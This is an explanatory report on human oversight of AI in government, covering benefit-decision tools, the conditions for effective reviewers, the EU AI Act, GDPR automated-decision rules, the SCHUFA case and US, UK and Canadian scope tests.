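# Human oversight in government AI: national research centres and standards for public-sector use

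## How governments organise their use of AI

Governments use AI to sort benefit claims, flag possible fraud, translate documents, answer questions from the public and draft decisions for officials to sign. Most governments promise that a person stays in charge. Human oversight refers to the arrangements for keeping that promise, which let people understand, check, change or stop what an AI system does. What these arrangements can achieve depends a good deal on the kind of system and on who in government can set and enforce the rules for its use.

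### Four kinds of system

Officials use the word "AI" for software that works in very different ways, and some of their rules also cover software that few engineers would call AI. The oldest kind is rule-based automation, in which programmers write conditions that the software applies identically to every case. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives the example of a system that rejects applicants under 18 because the regulation says that only adults qualify. When such a system makes a mistake, someone can usually find the line of code that caused it.

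In statistical scoring, developers give a model thousands of past cases with known outcomes. The model finds patterns that link the features of a case to its outcome, then gives each new case a number, such as the probability that a payment is fraudulent. Fraud detection is the classic public-sector use. Canada's employment department, for example, uses AI to identify possible misuse of the Old Age Security pension, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026). Because a score is based on people who resemble the applicant on paper, it can be wrong about the applicant even when the software works as its developers intended.

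Generative AI produces new text, images or sound. Most of it runs on foundation models, which the National Audit Office's *The NAO's AI Strategy* (2026) describes as large, general-purpose models that organisations can adapt to many tasks. Those that handle text are called large language models. Some applications also connect the model to trusted documents, so that its answers don't rely only on its training. The British government's in-house AI team built a generative AI tool, Consult, to sort the public's responses to consultations. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* notes that it runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Such tools can omit or invent information in fluent prose, and a busy reader can easily miss these errors.

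An AI agent carries out a task over several steps, using tools and taking actions. An agent given an incomplete application might search the file, write to a hospital for the missing record and update the case when the reply arrives. Some government software already acts on its own findings. The US Department of Veterans Affairs lists a security product as "AI Behavioral Anomaly Detection w/ Automated Enforcement", one of the high-stakes uses in GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Enforcing a security rule is a much narrower job than handling a whole case, but in both the software acts before anyone has read its output.

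The potential harm depends on how a technique is used as well as on the technique itself. A language model can do little harm when it summarises a news article for a policy team, but using the same model to summarise an applicant's medical file can leave that person without an income.

### A disability benefit agency

A hypothetical agency that pays disability benefits has more claims than its staff can read closely. A rule-based check first confirms age and residence. A statistical model trained on past claims then scores how likely each new claimant is to meet the medical test. Next, a language model summarises the file and drafts a decision to grant or refuse the claim, with reasons. A caseworker reads the draft and signs it.

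The caseworker is the reviewer, and because no decision takes effect without a signature, there is a human in the loop. If the agency let the system pay high-scoring claims by itself while a supervisor watched and could step in, the human would be on the loop. Rejecting the system's recommendation is an override. Formally, the AI output is only decision support, because the caseworker decides. But suppose a claimant has a condition that comes and goes, and a thin medical record because she rarely sees a doctor. The model gives her a low score, and the draft refusal reads well. Whether the caseworker notices the problem depends on the time available, the training, what the screen shows, and how managers treat staff who disagree with the system's recommendations.

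This arrangement is ordinary. Canada's guide lists software that reviews benefit applications and recommends approval or denial to an officer. The UK government's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* gives the example of a machine-learning score that helps a department determine eligibility for benefits. *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that some of Veterans Affairs' AI systems help process benefits.

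### Who does what

A central office sets AI rules for the whole administration, so an agency like this one does not write all of its own. In the United States, that office is the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and management. Its current memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), requires every agency to have a chief AI officer, who both promotes the technology and oversees its use by keeping the agency's list of AI uses and tracking the riskier ones. In Canada, the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, issues the rules, and its Secretariat maintains the questionnaire that departments use to assess a planned system. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency writes the policy. It also receives reports of high-risk uses, according to the APS Academy's *Policy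 for the responsible use of AI in government*. The British counterpart is the Government Digital Service, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

The agency, rather than these offices, deploys the benefit system and is responsible for it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* assigns the duties to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, unless the head of the department names someone else. Australian agencies must assign an accountable owner to each use of AI within the policy's scope, according to the Digital Transformation Agency (2026).

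The people who understand a model best often work for a contractor rather than for the agency or the central office. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found contractors involved in about 63% of the US entries that say who developed the system, and in 72% of those in full deployment. Whether an agency can find out why its model gave a claimant a low score may therefore depend on what its contract allows it to inspect. Canada's directive deals with this by reserving the government's right to open and test proprietary components for an audit, an investigation or a court case.

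Governments fund or set up national research centres to study, test or build AI. These centres supply evidence and expertise. They can show that a model performs badly on some group of claimants, but the agency generally decides whether to start or stop using it.

Public auditors also check how government bodies use AI. In late 2023 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the AI inventories of 23 civilian agencies with the federal requirements. It made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, 15 of which needed to fix or complete their inventories. Inspectors general do similar work inside a single agency. In September 2026 the Small Business Administration's inspector general called for an AI governance board, a generative AI strategy and better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step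 up its AI game* (2026). Britain's National Audit Office has written questions for the audit committees of public bodies to put to managers. Digital Watch's *UK NAO guide sets AI oversight questions for public bodies* highlights the guide's warning against assuming that productivity gains will become savings across an organisation.

Auditors examine the system and seldom look at individual cases. A claimant with a thin medical record whose claim is refused can complain to an ombudsman, who investigates and recommends a remedy, or go to a tribunal or court, which can set the refusal aside. But judges normally see only the cases people bring, and most people who are wrongly refused never bring one.

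### Statutes, directives, standards and guidance

Rules for government AI come in four forms, and the practical difference between them lies in what follows when an agency ignores them.

A statute is law passed by the legislature, and no agency can waive it. A person harmed by a decision that breaches a statute can ask a court to overturn the decision, as people did over Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme. But many statutory duties give individuals no grounds to sue. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* recounts that US agencies' duty to publish an inventory of their AI uses began in an executive order and that Congress later put it into statute. When agencies fell short of this duty, GAO gave them a list of recommendations.

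A binding directive is an order from the centre of government to its own departments. It binds officials, and the penalties are mostly internal. In Canada, the Treasury Board can respond to a breach with any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows, against institutions or individuals. In the United States, agencies must stop using high-impact AI, the federal class for systems that weigh heavily in consequential decisions, if they cannot control its risks. FedScoop found that around the time of an April 2026 compliance deadline, several agencies added detail to some entries in their inventories and removed the high-impact label from others. Some of those changes may have corrected honest mistakes, but removing the label also removes the duties attached to it, and agencies initially decide for themselves whether the label applies. Directives are also easy to replace. The 2025 OMB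 memo rescinded one that the previous administration had issued a year earlier.

A technical standard sets out how to do something, such as which tests to run, what to log or which facts to publish. It is usually voluntary unless a law, a policy or a contract requires it. *Australia Releases National AI Technical Standard to Guide Public Sector Use* (Werner, 2025) reported that Australia had introduced a technical standard for government AI covering a system's whole life cycle. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for telling the public about an algorithmic tool, shows that a standard may achieve little at first. Ministers made it mandatory for central government in 2024, but few records appeared for most of that year. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, admitted that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough the need to be transparent" (quoted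 from the Guardian in Burges Salmon's *How is AI being used in UK government*). By May 2025 there were 59 records, 53 of them less than a year old, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The timing suggests that public embarrassment did at least as much as the mandate to get records published.

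The UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* is advisory, so an agency that disregards it breaks no rule. The agency may still have to explain its decision later, because auditors draw on guidance when they decide what counts as good practice. For example, the National Audit Office drew on the government's AI Playbook, which is also advisory, for its questions to audit committees.

Statutes, directives, standards and guidance can all apply to the same benefit claim. Statute sets out who qualifies and how to appeal, while a directive may require the agency to assess the model before launch. A standard can specify what the system must record when a caseworker overrides it. Guidance typically covers how to lay out the caseworker's screen.

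### From principles to adoption

The binding rules grew out of statements of principle. In 2018, Canada and other members of the Digital Nations group drew up a shared approach to responsible government AI, while Canadian officials were already working on binding rules. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* traces that work from a white paper begun in 2016 to the launch of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in March 2019, which new systems had to comply with from April 2020. The first Trump administration ordered US agencies to inventory their AI in 2020, and the Biden administration added risk assessments in 2023. From 2025 the emphasis moved to adoption. Canada published a strategy in March 2025 to speed up adoption across its public service, OMB told US agencies in April to remove barriers to it, and Australia's Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the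 responsible use of AI in government* (2025) combined new duties with the aim of "accelerated and sustainable adoption". In August 2026 the US government's personnel office also advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact class, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

### How much AI governments use

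The United States has the fullest public count of government AI uses. Its 2025 inventory, which OMB published in April 2026, lists 3,611. GovExec reported this as a 105% rise on the year before and Brookings as a 69% rise, because they started from different 2024 totals. GovExec used 1,757, while the shares that Brookings gives imply about 2,130. Part of the growth is better reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 and told FedScoop that the cause was a change in what it reported, chiefly the inclusion of research projects. About half of all entries in the 2025 inventory, 1,818, were in deployment or pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), and roughly 9% had already been retired.

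In other respects the total is too low, because it leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It also excludes ordinary commercial products, which agencies report in a separate, consolidated return because listing each instance would be impracticable, according to OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). That second omission matters more every year as agencies adopt chatbots. A senior OMB official said in April 2026 that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. A caseworker who pastes a claimant's file into a general-purpose assistant may be using AI on a decision that no individual inventory entry describes.

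Other countries count differently, so their totals are not comparable. Canada's first register, from November 2025, lists over 400 systems from 42 institutions. Some are still at the research stage, and the oldest dates from 1994. The register also omits AI inside low-risk commercial products, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025), and a second version is due by the end of 2026. Australian agencies must keep internal registers, and the last of the new requirements takes effect this month. For Britain, a better measure is how widely government bodies use AI. In 2024 AI was not yet widely used across government, although 70% of the bodies that answered a survey were piloting or planning it, according to the National Audit Office's *Government encouraged to tackle barriers to realising the benefits of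 AI*. Compare the Cloud's *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI* reports that by 2026 every department used AI and 63% had a formal AI strategy, up from 35% a year earlier.

Most government AI is used for less consequential work than deciding disability claims. American agencies classed 445 of their 3,611 uses as high-impact, including 215 at Veterans Affairs. The Social Security Administration, which runs the main federal disability programmes, reported 17 uses that support service delivery and benefits processing. Agencies must give details of testing, impact assessment, monitoring and appeals for high-impact systems, but Brookings found that more than 85% of those deployed lacked at least some of that information.

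## What human oversight requires

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes human oversight as supervision by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence how the system operates or what follows from its output. To protect anyone, the supervisor must be able to act, for example by stepping in while the system is running, reversing a faulty decision or adjusting a setting.

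*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds two further requirements to the definition. Oversight must be deliberate and effective, meaning that it makes harm rarer or less severe. These harms include those that people cause by intervening, as when a caseworker overrides a correct recommendation. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a separate matter. The choice of definition affects what a government can honestly promise, because a department whose reviewers miss most errors has human oversight under Sterz and colleagues' definition but not under the stricter one.

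### In, on and over the loop

Officials usually describe a person's role by its position relative to a "loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, instead define the role causally, by what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, no output takes effect unless the person acts, whereas with a human on the loop, the output takes effect by default but the person can divert it.

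On an older scale of automation levels, the computer acts only if a human approves at one level, and acts unless a human vetoes within a set time at the next. In a benefit agency, the practical difference between these adjacent levels is large. If every caseworker were ill for a week, the approval system would decide no claims, while the veto system would decide all of them without human review.

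An official whose signature is required is a "human in the loop" even if signing has become routine, so the term doesn't indicate how closely anyone looked. Timing matters more for supervisors "on the loop". A supervisor who can block a payment before it goes out can protect that claimant, while one who reads the logs each Friday can only change how the system treats later claimants. Officials can also act in advance, for example by barring the system from refusing any claim on its own. Baum and Laux count all of these as corrective roles, but only a supervisor who acts before the output takes effect can change the current decision.

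The people who govern the system as a whole sit above both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places them "over the loop", where they set objectives and review overall performance, and *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) lists a similar model, "human in command". In government these are the senior officials who decide whether the system runs at all and on which claims. They may never open a file, but they can withdraw a model that keeps recommending refusals a caseworker could only override one at a time.

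### When a reviewer's presence counts

When an AI model drafts a refusal for a disability claimant with a thin medical record, the caseworker can protect the claimant only if she has the file itself and some knowledge of where the model tends to fail. She also needs the competence to recognise that a fluctuating illness often leaves few records, the authority to override the refusal, and time to read the file before signing. Finally, she needs a reason to review the case carefully, and she has little reason if managers count only closed cases.

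Sterz and colleagues arrive at a similar list by asking what must be true for a person to avert a risk. Their answer has four parts:

- **Causal power:** some action open to the person would make a real difference. A stop button that doesn't work is a "pseudo-option".
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough to see the risk and to know which action would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** the person can choose that action and carry it through, which someone exhausted or numbed by boredom may be unable to do.
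- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their four conditions because they treat it as something that makes the others more likely. Time is also missing because its effect is indirect. A rushed reviewer loses epistemic access and, in extreme cases, the chance to act at all. The practical list is easier for managers to use because they can provide training and time. But it can obscure the need for self-control. A caseworker with plenty of time may still stop paying attention when the system is nearly always right.

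On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so an agency that leaves its caseworkers without information or real choices cannot fairly blame them for errors in the decisions they sign. People seem to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026) found in an experiment involving a drone crash that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than participants who had one.

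Good intentions are the hardest condition for an agency to secure. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with bad or conflicting motives, but suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. Conflicting duties can compromise even conscientious staff. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a recruiter who must both prevent unfairness and invite only the candidates who look best. A caseworker with a target for closing cases faces a similar conflict.

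The four conditions are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" vague so that the standard can fit different settings. This vagueness also makes it easy for an agency to declare itself compliant. *Humanwashing* (2026) repeats a harsher criticism, that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape blame for the harm. Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence on human reviewers is mixed, but argue against dismissing oversight before anyone has said what would make it work. The criticism is strongest when an agency announces a reviewer without providing for any of the four conditions.

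### Meaningful human control

Governments also promise "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners and states wanted people to remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and morally responsible for them, but had no detailed theory of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, supplied one as a set of requirements for designers. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, because that person may only be pressing a button whenever a light comes on.

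Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Disability benefit exists because some people's conditions prevent them from working. A model that in effect rewards frequent visits to the doctor does not meet the tracking condition, even if a caseworker signs the decision.

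The tracing condition requires that every outcome be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. Otherwise there may be a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. This could happen at a benefit agency if the caseworker trusted the score, the manager trusted the contractor's tests, and the contractor trusted the agency's data.

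Sterz and colleagues assess a particular overseer, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven assess the system together with everyone behind it. An agency can pass one test and fail the other if it pairs an excellent reviewer with a model that omits legally relevant factors, or runs a well-designed system whose individual decisions nobody checks.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for high-risk systems, which include many used in policing, migration, education, employment and access to essential services. Article 14 mainly covers what the provider, the organisation that develops the system, must build. Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A public agency is usually a deployer, but it can be both if it develops its own system.

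As the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Paragraph 4 then lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

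- **(a) Understand and monitor the system.** Overseers must be able to grasp its capacities and limits and to notice anomalies and faults. A caseworker would need to know, for instance, that the model does badly on thin records.
- **(b) Remain aware of automation bias,** the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The item concerns awareness and does not set any limit on how much reviewers actually defer.
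- **(c) Interpret the output correctly.** A caseworker should not read a low score as a finding about this claimant's health.
- **(d) Decline to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output,** in any particular situation.
- **(e) Intervene or halt the system** with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. For a benefit system, that might mean sending all pending claims to staff.

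Sterz and colleagues find the list uneven because a stop button is much more concrete than "understanding." They also point out that it never mentions the system's inputs. This would matter to the claimant with the thin record, because the caseworker could interpret her score correctly and still miss that the evidence behind it was incomplete.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule requires human approval before action, whereas paragraph 4 mostly requires that people be able to intervene. According to the Act's explanatory recital, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, the two people may work for the same organisation,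 and one may be the system's operator. In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, a wrong match can lead to someone losing their liberty, but the rule does not apply in these fields where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

### Article 26 and the postponement

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk as defined in the Act, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the regulator. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is not registered in the EU database.

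The two articles cover the conditions for a useful reviewer unevenly:

| What the reviewer needs | Closest condition in Sterz and colleagues | Where the AI Act covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Epistemic access | Article 14(4)(a) and (c) |
| Competence | Supports all four conditions | Article 26(2) |
| Authority to override | Causal power | Articles 14(4)(d) and (e), 26(2) |
| Time | Epistemic access; sometimes causal power | Not named; arguably part of "support" in Article 26(2) |
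| A reason to act | Fitting intentions | Little direct equivalent |

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The legislators explained that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready.

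Systems in use before those dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that launches a scoring system in mid-2027 could run it for three years before Article 14 applied. The same regulation also weakened a general duty on staff knowledge, so that organisations must now support the development of AI literacy rather than ensure a sufficient level of it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

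Regulators will also have to decide what counts as proof of compliance. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), methods are likely to range from simple checklists to costly empirical evaluations. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but finding out whether staff would press it in time requires testing them.

### What the UK's AI Playbook asks of departments

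The UK Government's AI Playbook (2025) asks departments to have "meaningful human control at the right stages". People should validate any high-risk decision that AI influences, and departments should make sure they can spot risks and intervene. Departments should also document where meaningful review takes place and what additional information the reviewer will consider. The last request is useful because a reviewer who sees only the AI's output has nothing to check it against.

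The Playbook recognises that nobody can approve each reply from a chatbot, so it calls for human control at other stages, through testing before launch, regular checks of the live tool, and a way for users to report problems and trigger a human review. Each project should have a senior responsible owner who answers for the use of AI, and a plan for keeping essential services going if the department has to switch the system off.

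This advice covers more systems than Article 14 does, and departments can follow it now, but it isn't binding. It also leaves departments to decide how much human involvement is meaningful, based on factors such as a decision's complexity and impact. The UK Government's shorter statement of the principles, online in July 2026, tells departments that humans must validate "all high-risk decisions influenced by AI". A department with many such decisions and few staff could nominally meet this requirement by having someone review each decision for a few seconds.

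### Explanation, audit, appeal and accountability

An agency can explain its decisions, commission audits, hear appeals and name an accountable official without anyone being able to stop a bad decision before it takes effect. An explanation informs the reviewer but gives them no power to act. An audit contributes to oversight only when someone with power over the system reads the findings and changes the system.

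An appeal normally comes after the decision, and the Playbook warns against relying on such challenges alone. Accountability is the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct. The Playbook makes the public organisation responsible for any AI-supported decision. This establishes who must answer for a wrongful refusal, but does not give anyone the means to prevent it.

### Three cases

A caseworker who has 40 seconds per file and must sign every decision is in the loop and has the formal power to refuse. But nobody can weigh a medical history in 40 seconds, so she lacks epistemic access on the medical question and her signature adds little. Short reviews can still be useful. Sterz and colleagues accept that a worker who hits a stop button in a split second can be overseeing a factory robot, because the danger is plain to see. Similarly, 40 seconds may be enough to check that a date of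 birth matches a passport. The agency could honestly say that she checks identity details, but not that she reviews eligibility.

A supervisor watches a dashboard that shows how many claims the system has approved and refused. If she can only watch, there is no oversight. The ability to pause the system would give her causal power, but she would still need to know when to use it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that monitoring requires a signal that separates a bad action from an unusual one. A jump in refusals might mean a faulty update or a batch of weak claims, and she can't tell which from the totals alone. A steady refusal rate could also hide the same error repeated against people with thin records. With access to individual files and a working pause control, she could oversee the system as a whole, but the dashboard alone gives her too little information to protect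 a particular claimant.

If a reviewer has enough time and may override any recommendation, having to justify each override in writing does not stop the review from being oversight. It does give the reviewer an incentive to agree, because agreeing takes only a click. Sterz and colleagues expect accountability to make some reviewers more careful, but they warn that people who doubt they can explain an override well may let the system's output stand. An experienced caseworker's unease about a file is often hard to put into words. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes asking reviewers to document their reasons for agreeing too, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. That evens out the effort, provided managers allow time for the extra writing. Otherwise reviewers will probably paste the same sentence into every file.

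## When a decision counts as automated

Several legal systems attach special safeguards to decisions that a machine makes alone, so those safeguards may no longer apply once an agency adds a human reviewer. This can happen even when the review gives claimants little protection, as when a caseworker signs refusals after 40 seconds of reading. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for British local government, describes two roles for human review in data protection law. Review helps determine whether a decision is "solely automated", and the law can also require it. The first role gives agencies a reason to appoint reviewers even if those reviewers catch no errors.

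LOTI notes that many decisions that do not count as automated still carry obligations of human review and transparency under wider data protection law or public-sector rules. But the specific rights to demand human intervention and contest the result depend on whether a decision counts as automated, and countries define this very differently.

### "Solely" automated in EU law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The right applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them "similarly significantly". Refusing a disability claim clearly meets the first and third conditions, so whether the right applies depends on what the caseworker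 contributes.

The EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a prohibition in principle, although it is phrased as a right, so an agency can breach it even if nobody complains. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with the person's explicit consent, or authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards. Public agencies mostly need the last exception. A disability agency also handles health data, which an automated decision may use only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest laid down in law.

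In December 2023, the Court limited the argument that a decision is not "solely" automated if a machine calculates and a person decides. The case was *OQ v Land Hessen*, better known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a private German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the lending decisions.

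The Court held that Article 22 still applied to the score. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and found that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision. A narrower reading would have left a gap, because the bank would have had to give its customer an explanation it could not provide, while SCHUFA, which could explain the score, would have had no duty to do so.

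A commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding. For a benefit agency, the equivalent fact would be how often caseworkers depart from the model. If a low score almost always leads to refusal, the agency may be making automated decisions even if caseworkers sign off on each one. However, the Court set no percentage, and a high rate of agreement is ambiguous, since careful reviewers would also agree with an accurate model most of the time.

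It is also unclear how far the ruling applies when one agency both calculates a score and uses it. The Court stressed that three parties were involved, and an agency that runs its own model cannot claim that someone else holds the explanation. A national court might therefore limit SCHUFA to scores that one organisation supplies to another. A broader reading is probably better, because a claimant whose score settles her case is in the same position whoever calculated it.

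### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose section 80 came fully into force on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling.

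This wording makes it harder for organisations to rely on a token reviewer, but the Act also relaxed the rules for decisions that count as automated. Organisations may generally make these decisions if they provide safeguards, whereas the GDPR bans them by default. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, so the disability agency gains less freedom than a parking authority would.

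With Parliament's approval, ministers may make regulations declaring that particular kinds of human involvement are or are not meaningful. The Act also sets different thresholds for different parts of the state. For law enforcement, only decisions with adverse effects count. For the intelligence services, a decision is "entirely" automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. If an official could have stepped in but never looked, the decision would not count as entirely automated under that test, although it would count as automated under the one for benefits.

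The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, interprets the general test in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should assess the decision for every person before it takes effect, and should be able to influence the outcome and have the authority to change it. She needs enough training to understand the system's logic and limits, and must take the relevant data into account. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count. Occasional spot checks do not count either, because the cases outside the sample get no review.

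The draft also excludes some automation that people might expect it to cover. If a person sets a simple rule in advance and software only applies it, the ICO regards the person as having made the decision. The disability agency's check that a claimant is old enough may therefore not count as an automated decision. The model's estimate of her health would count as one if nobody meaningfully reviewed it.

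The ICO consulted on the draft until 29 May 2026. Its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) acknowledges evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently. In recruitment, the ICO found that many employers described their tools as decision support when there was often no meaningful human involvement in practice, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. EPIC, an American privacy group, objected in its response to the ICO that the guidance addresses "an extremely narrow area" of automated decision-making. These concerns can both be true, because employers may wrongly place themselves outside the threshold, and even a correctly applied threshold excludes every system that has a diligent reviewer.

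### "Principal basis" in the United States

Under the US federal test in OMB's 2025 memo, M-25-21, AI is high-impact when officials use its output as "a principal basis" for what they decide or do, and the result has legal force or makes a real difference to matters such as people's civil rights, employment or access to government services. A use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". The memo does not apply to software that only follows rules people have defined.

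OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including deciding benefit claims, detecting benefit fraud and screening applicants for federal jobs. An agency can rebut the presumption if an official explains in writing to the chief AI officer why the use does not meet the definition. The agency must then publish a summary, and the chief AI officer can reverse the determination at any time. The Biden-era policy also left the final determination to agencies, according to the law firm Wiley in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* (2025).

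In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel office, advised agencies on how to apply this test to hiring. The argument of its director, Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, comes down to three premises:

1. A use is high-impact only if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects.
2. What counts as a principal basis depends on what in fact supplies the decision's justification.
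3. When an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the work, that review supplies the justification.

AI-assisted evaluation of job applicants is therefore generally not high-impact when officials work in this way. Kupor applies this conclusion to résumé summaries and to recommendations about who is unqualified. He also applies it to scores and rankings if an official can trace each score to the agency's adopted criteria and the applicant's own answers.

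The memo is stricter than its main conclusion suggests. Kupor writes that human oversight does not "by itself" exempt a use from being high-impact, and calls the inquiry "functional, not formal". A use is still high-impact if officials in practice approve outputs without examining the underlying record, or if an official's recorded reason for rejecting someone merely restates the machine's. A score that nobody can trace is probably a principal basis for the decision even if a person certifies it. OMB's memo takes precedence wherever the two conflict.

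OPM's *Hey Siri, hire a federal employee* argues that caution about AI has practical drawbacks. It puts the average time to hire at 87 days and argues that staff without a clear policy tend to do nothing, because they would be blamed for misusing AI while others enjoyed the benefits.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, told FedScoop that the guidance was generally a positive step. But he objected that a tool can escape the safeguards because it doesn't make the decision, even if it has "a really significant impact on an outcome". He found the treatment of applicant evaluations the most striking example, since a summary or recommendation will probably strongly affect who gets the job. He also noted that agencies had used similar reasoning in their AI inventories.

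The dispute is about the second premise. The reasons an official can cite to justify a decision can differ from what influenced her to make it. In the case of the claimant with the thin medical record, the file would support either refusing the claim for lack of evidence or writing to the claimant's doctor for more. If the caseworker refuses because the model drafted a refusal, the model has determined the outcome, even though her reasons may be sound and entirely her own.

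Kupor partly anticipates this by requiring agencies to ensure that the official would reach the same result from the source documents. That is the right test, but it is hard to apply once the official has seen the AI's answer. Agencies could find out by having some officials decide the same files without the AI. Kupor asks for sampling to establish the AI's accuracy, but not for this comparison. OMB's wording is a further difficulty, because "a principal basis" leaves room for more than one. An official's independent judgement could be one and the AI's recommendation another.

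In OPM's defence, a test based on influence alone would be very broad. A search engine influences which documents an official reads, and few people would want an impact assessment for each search. Still, both OPM and Anex-Ries point out that a high-impact label does not forbid a use. Applying the label too widely therefore causes extra work and delay, while applying it too narrowly harms applicants who never learn why they dropped out.

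### Canada's wider scope

Canada avoids most of this argument because its directive covers systems that make or support an administrative decision, regardless of how much the official contributes. The Government of Canada explains in its scope guide that the directive applies to systems used at any point in the process, even where "an officer makes the final decision". An administrative decision is one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A system that shows a caseworker a score or a summary of the claimant's file is within scope, even if a reviewer is added.

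Officials deliberately widened the wording from an earlier version, which covered systems that "recommend or make" a decision. The Government of Canada's *DADM 3rd review Phase 1 consultation* proposed replacing "recommend" with "support", saying the old term caused confusion and obscured the intention to include any automated system that influences the process. This is nearly the reverse of OPM's approach. Canada's guide lists AI résumé screening that picks candidates for interview as within scope, regardless of who makes the appointment.

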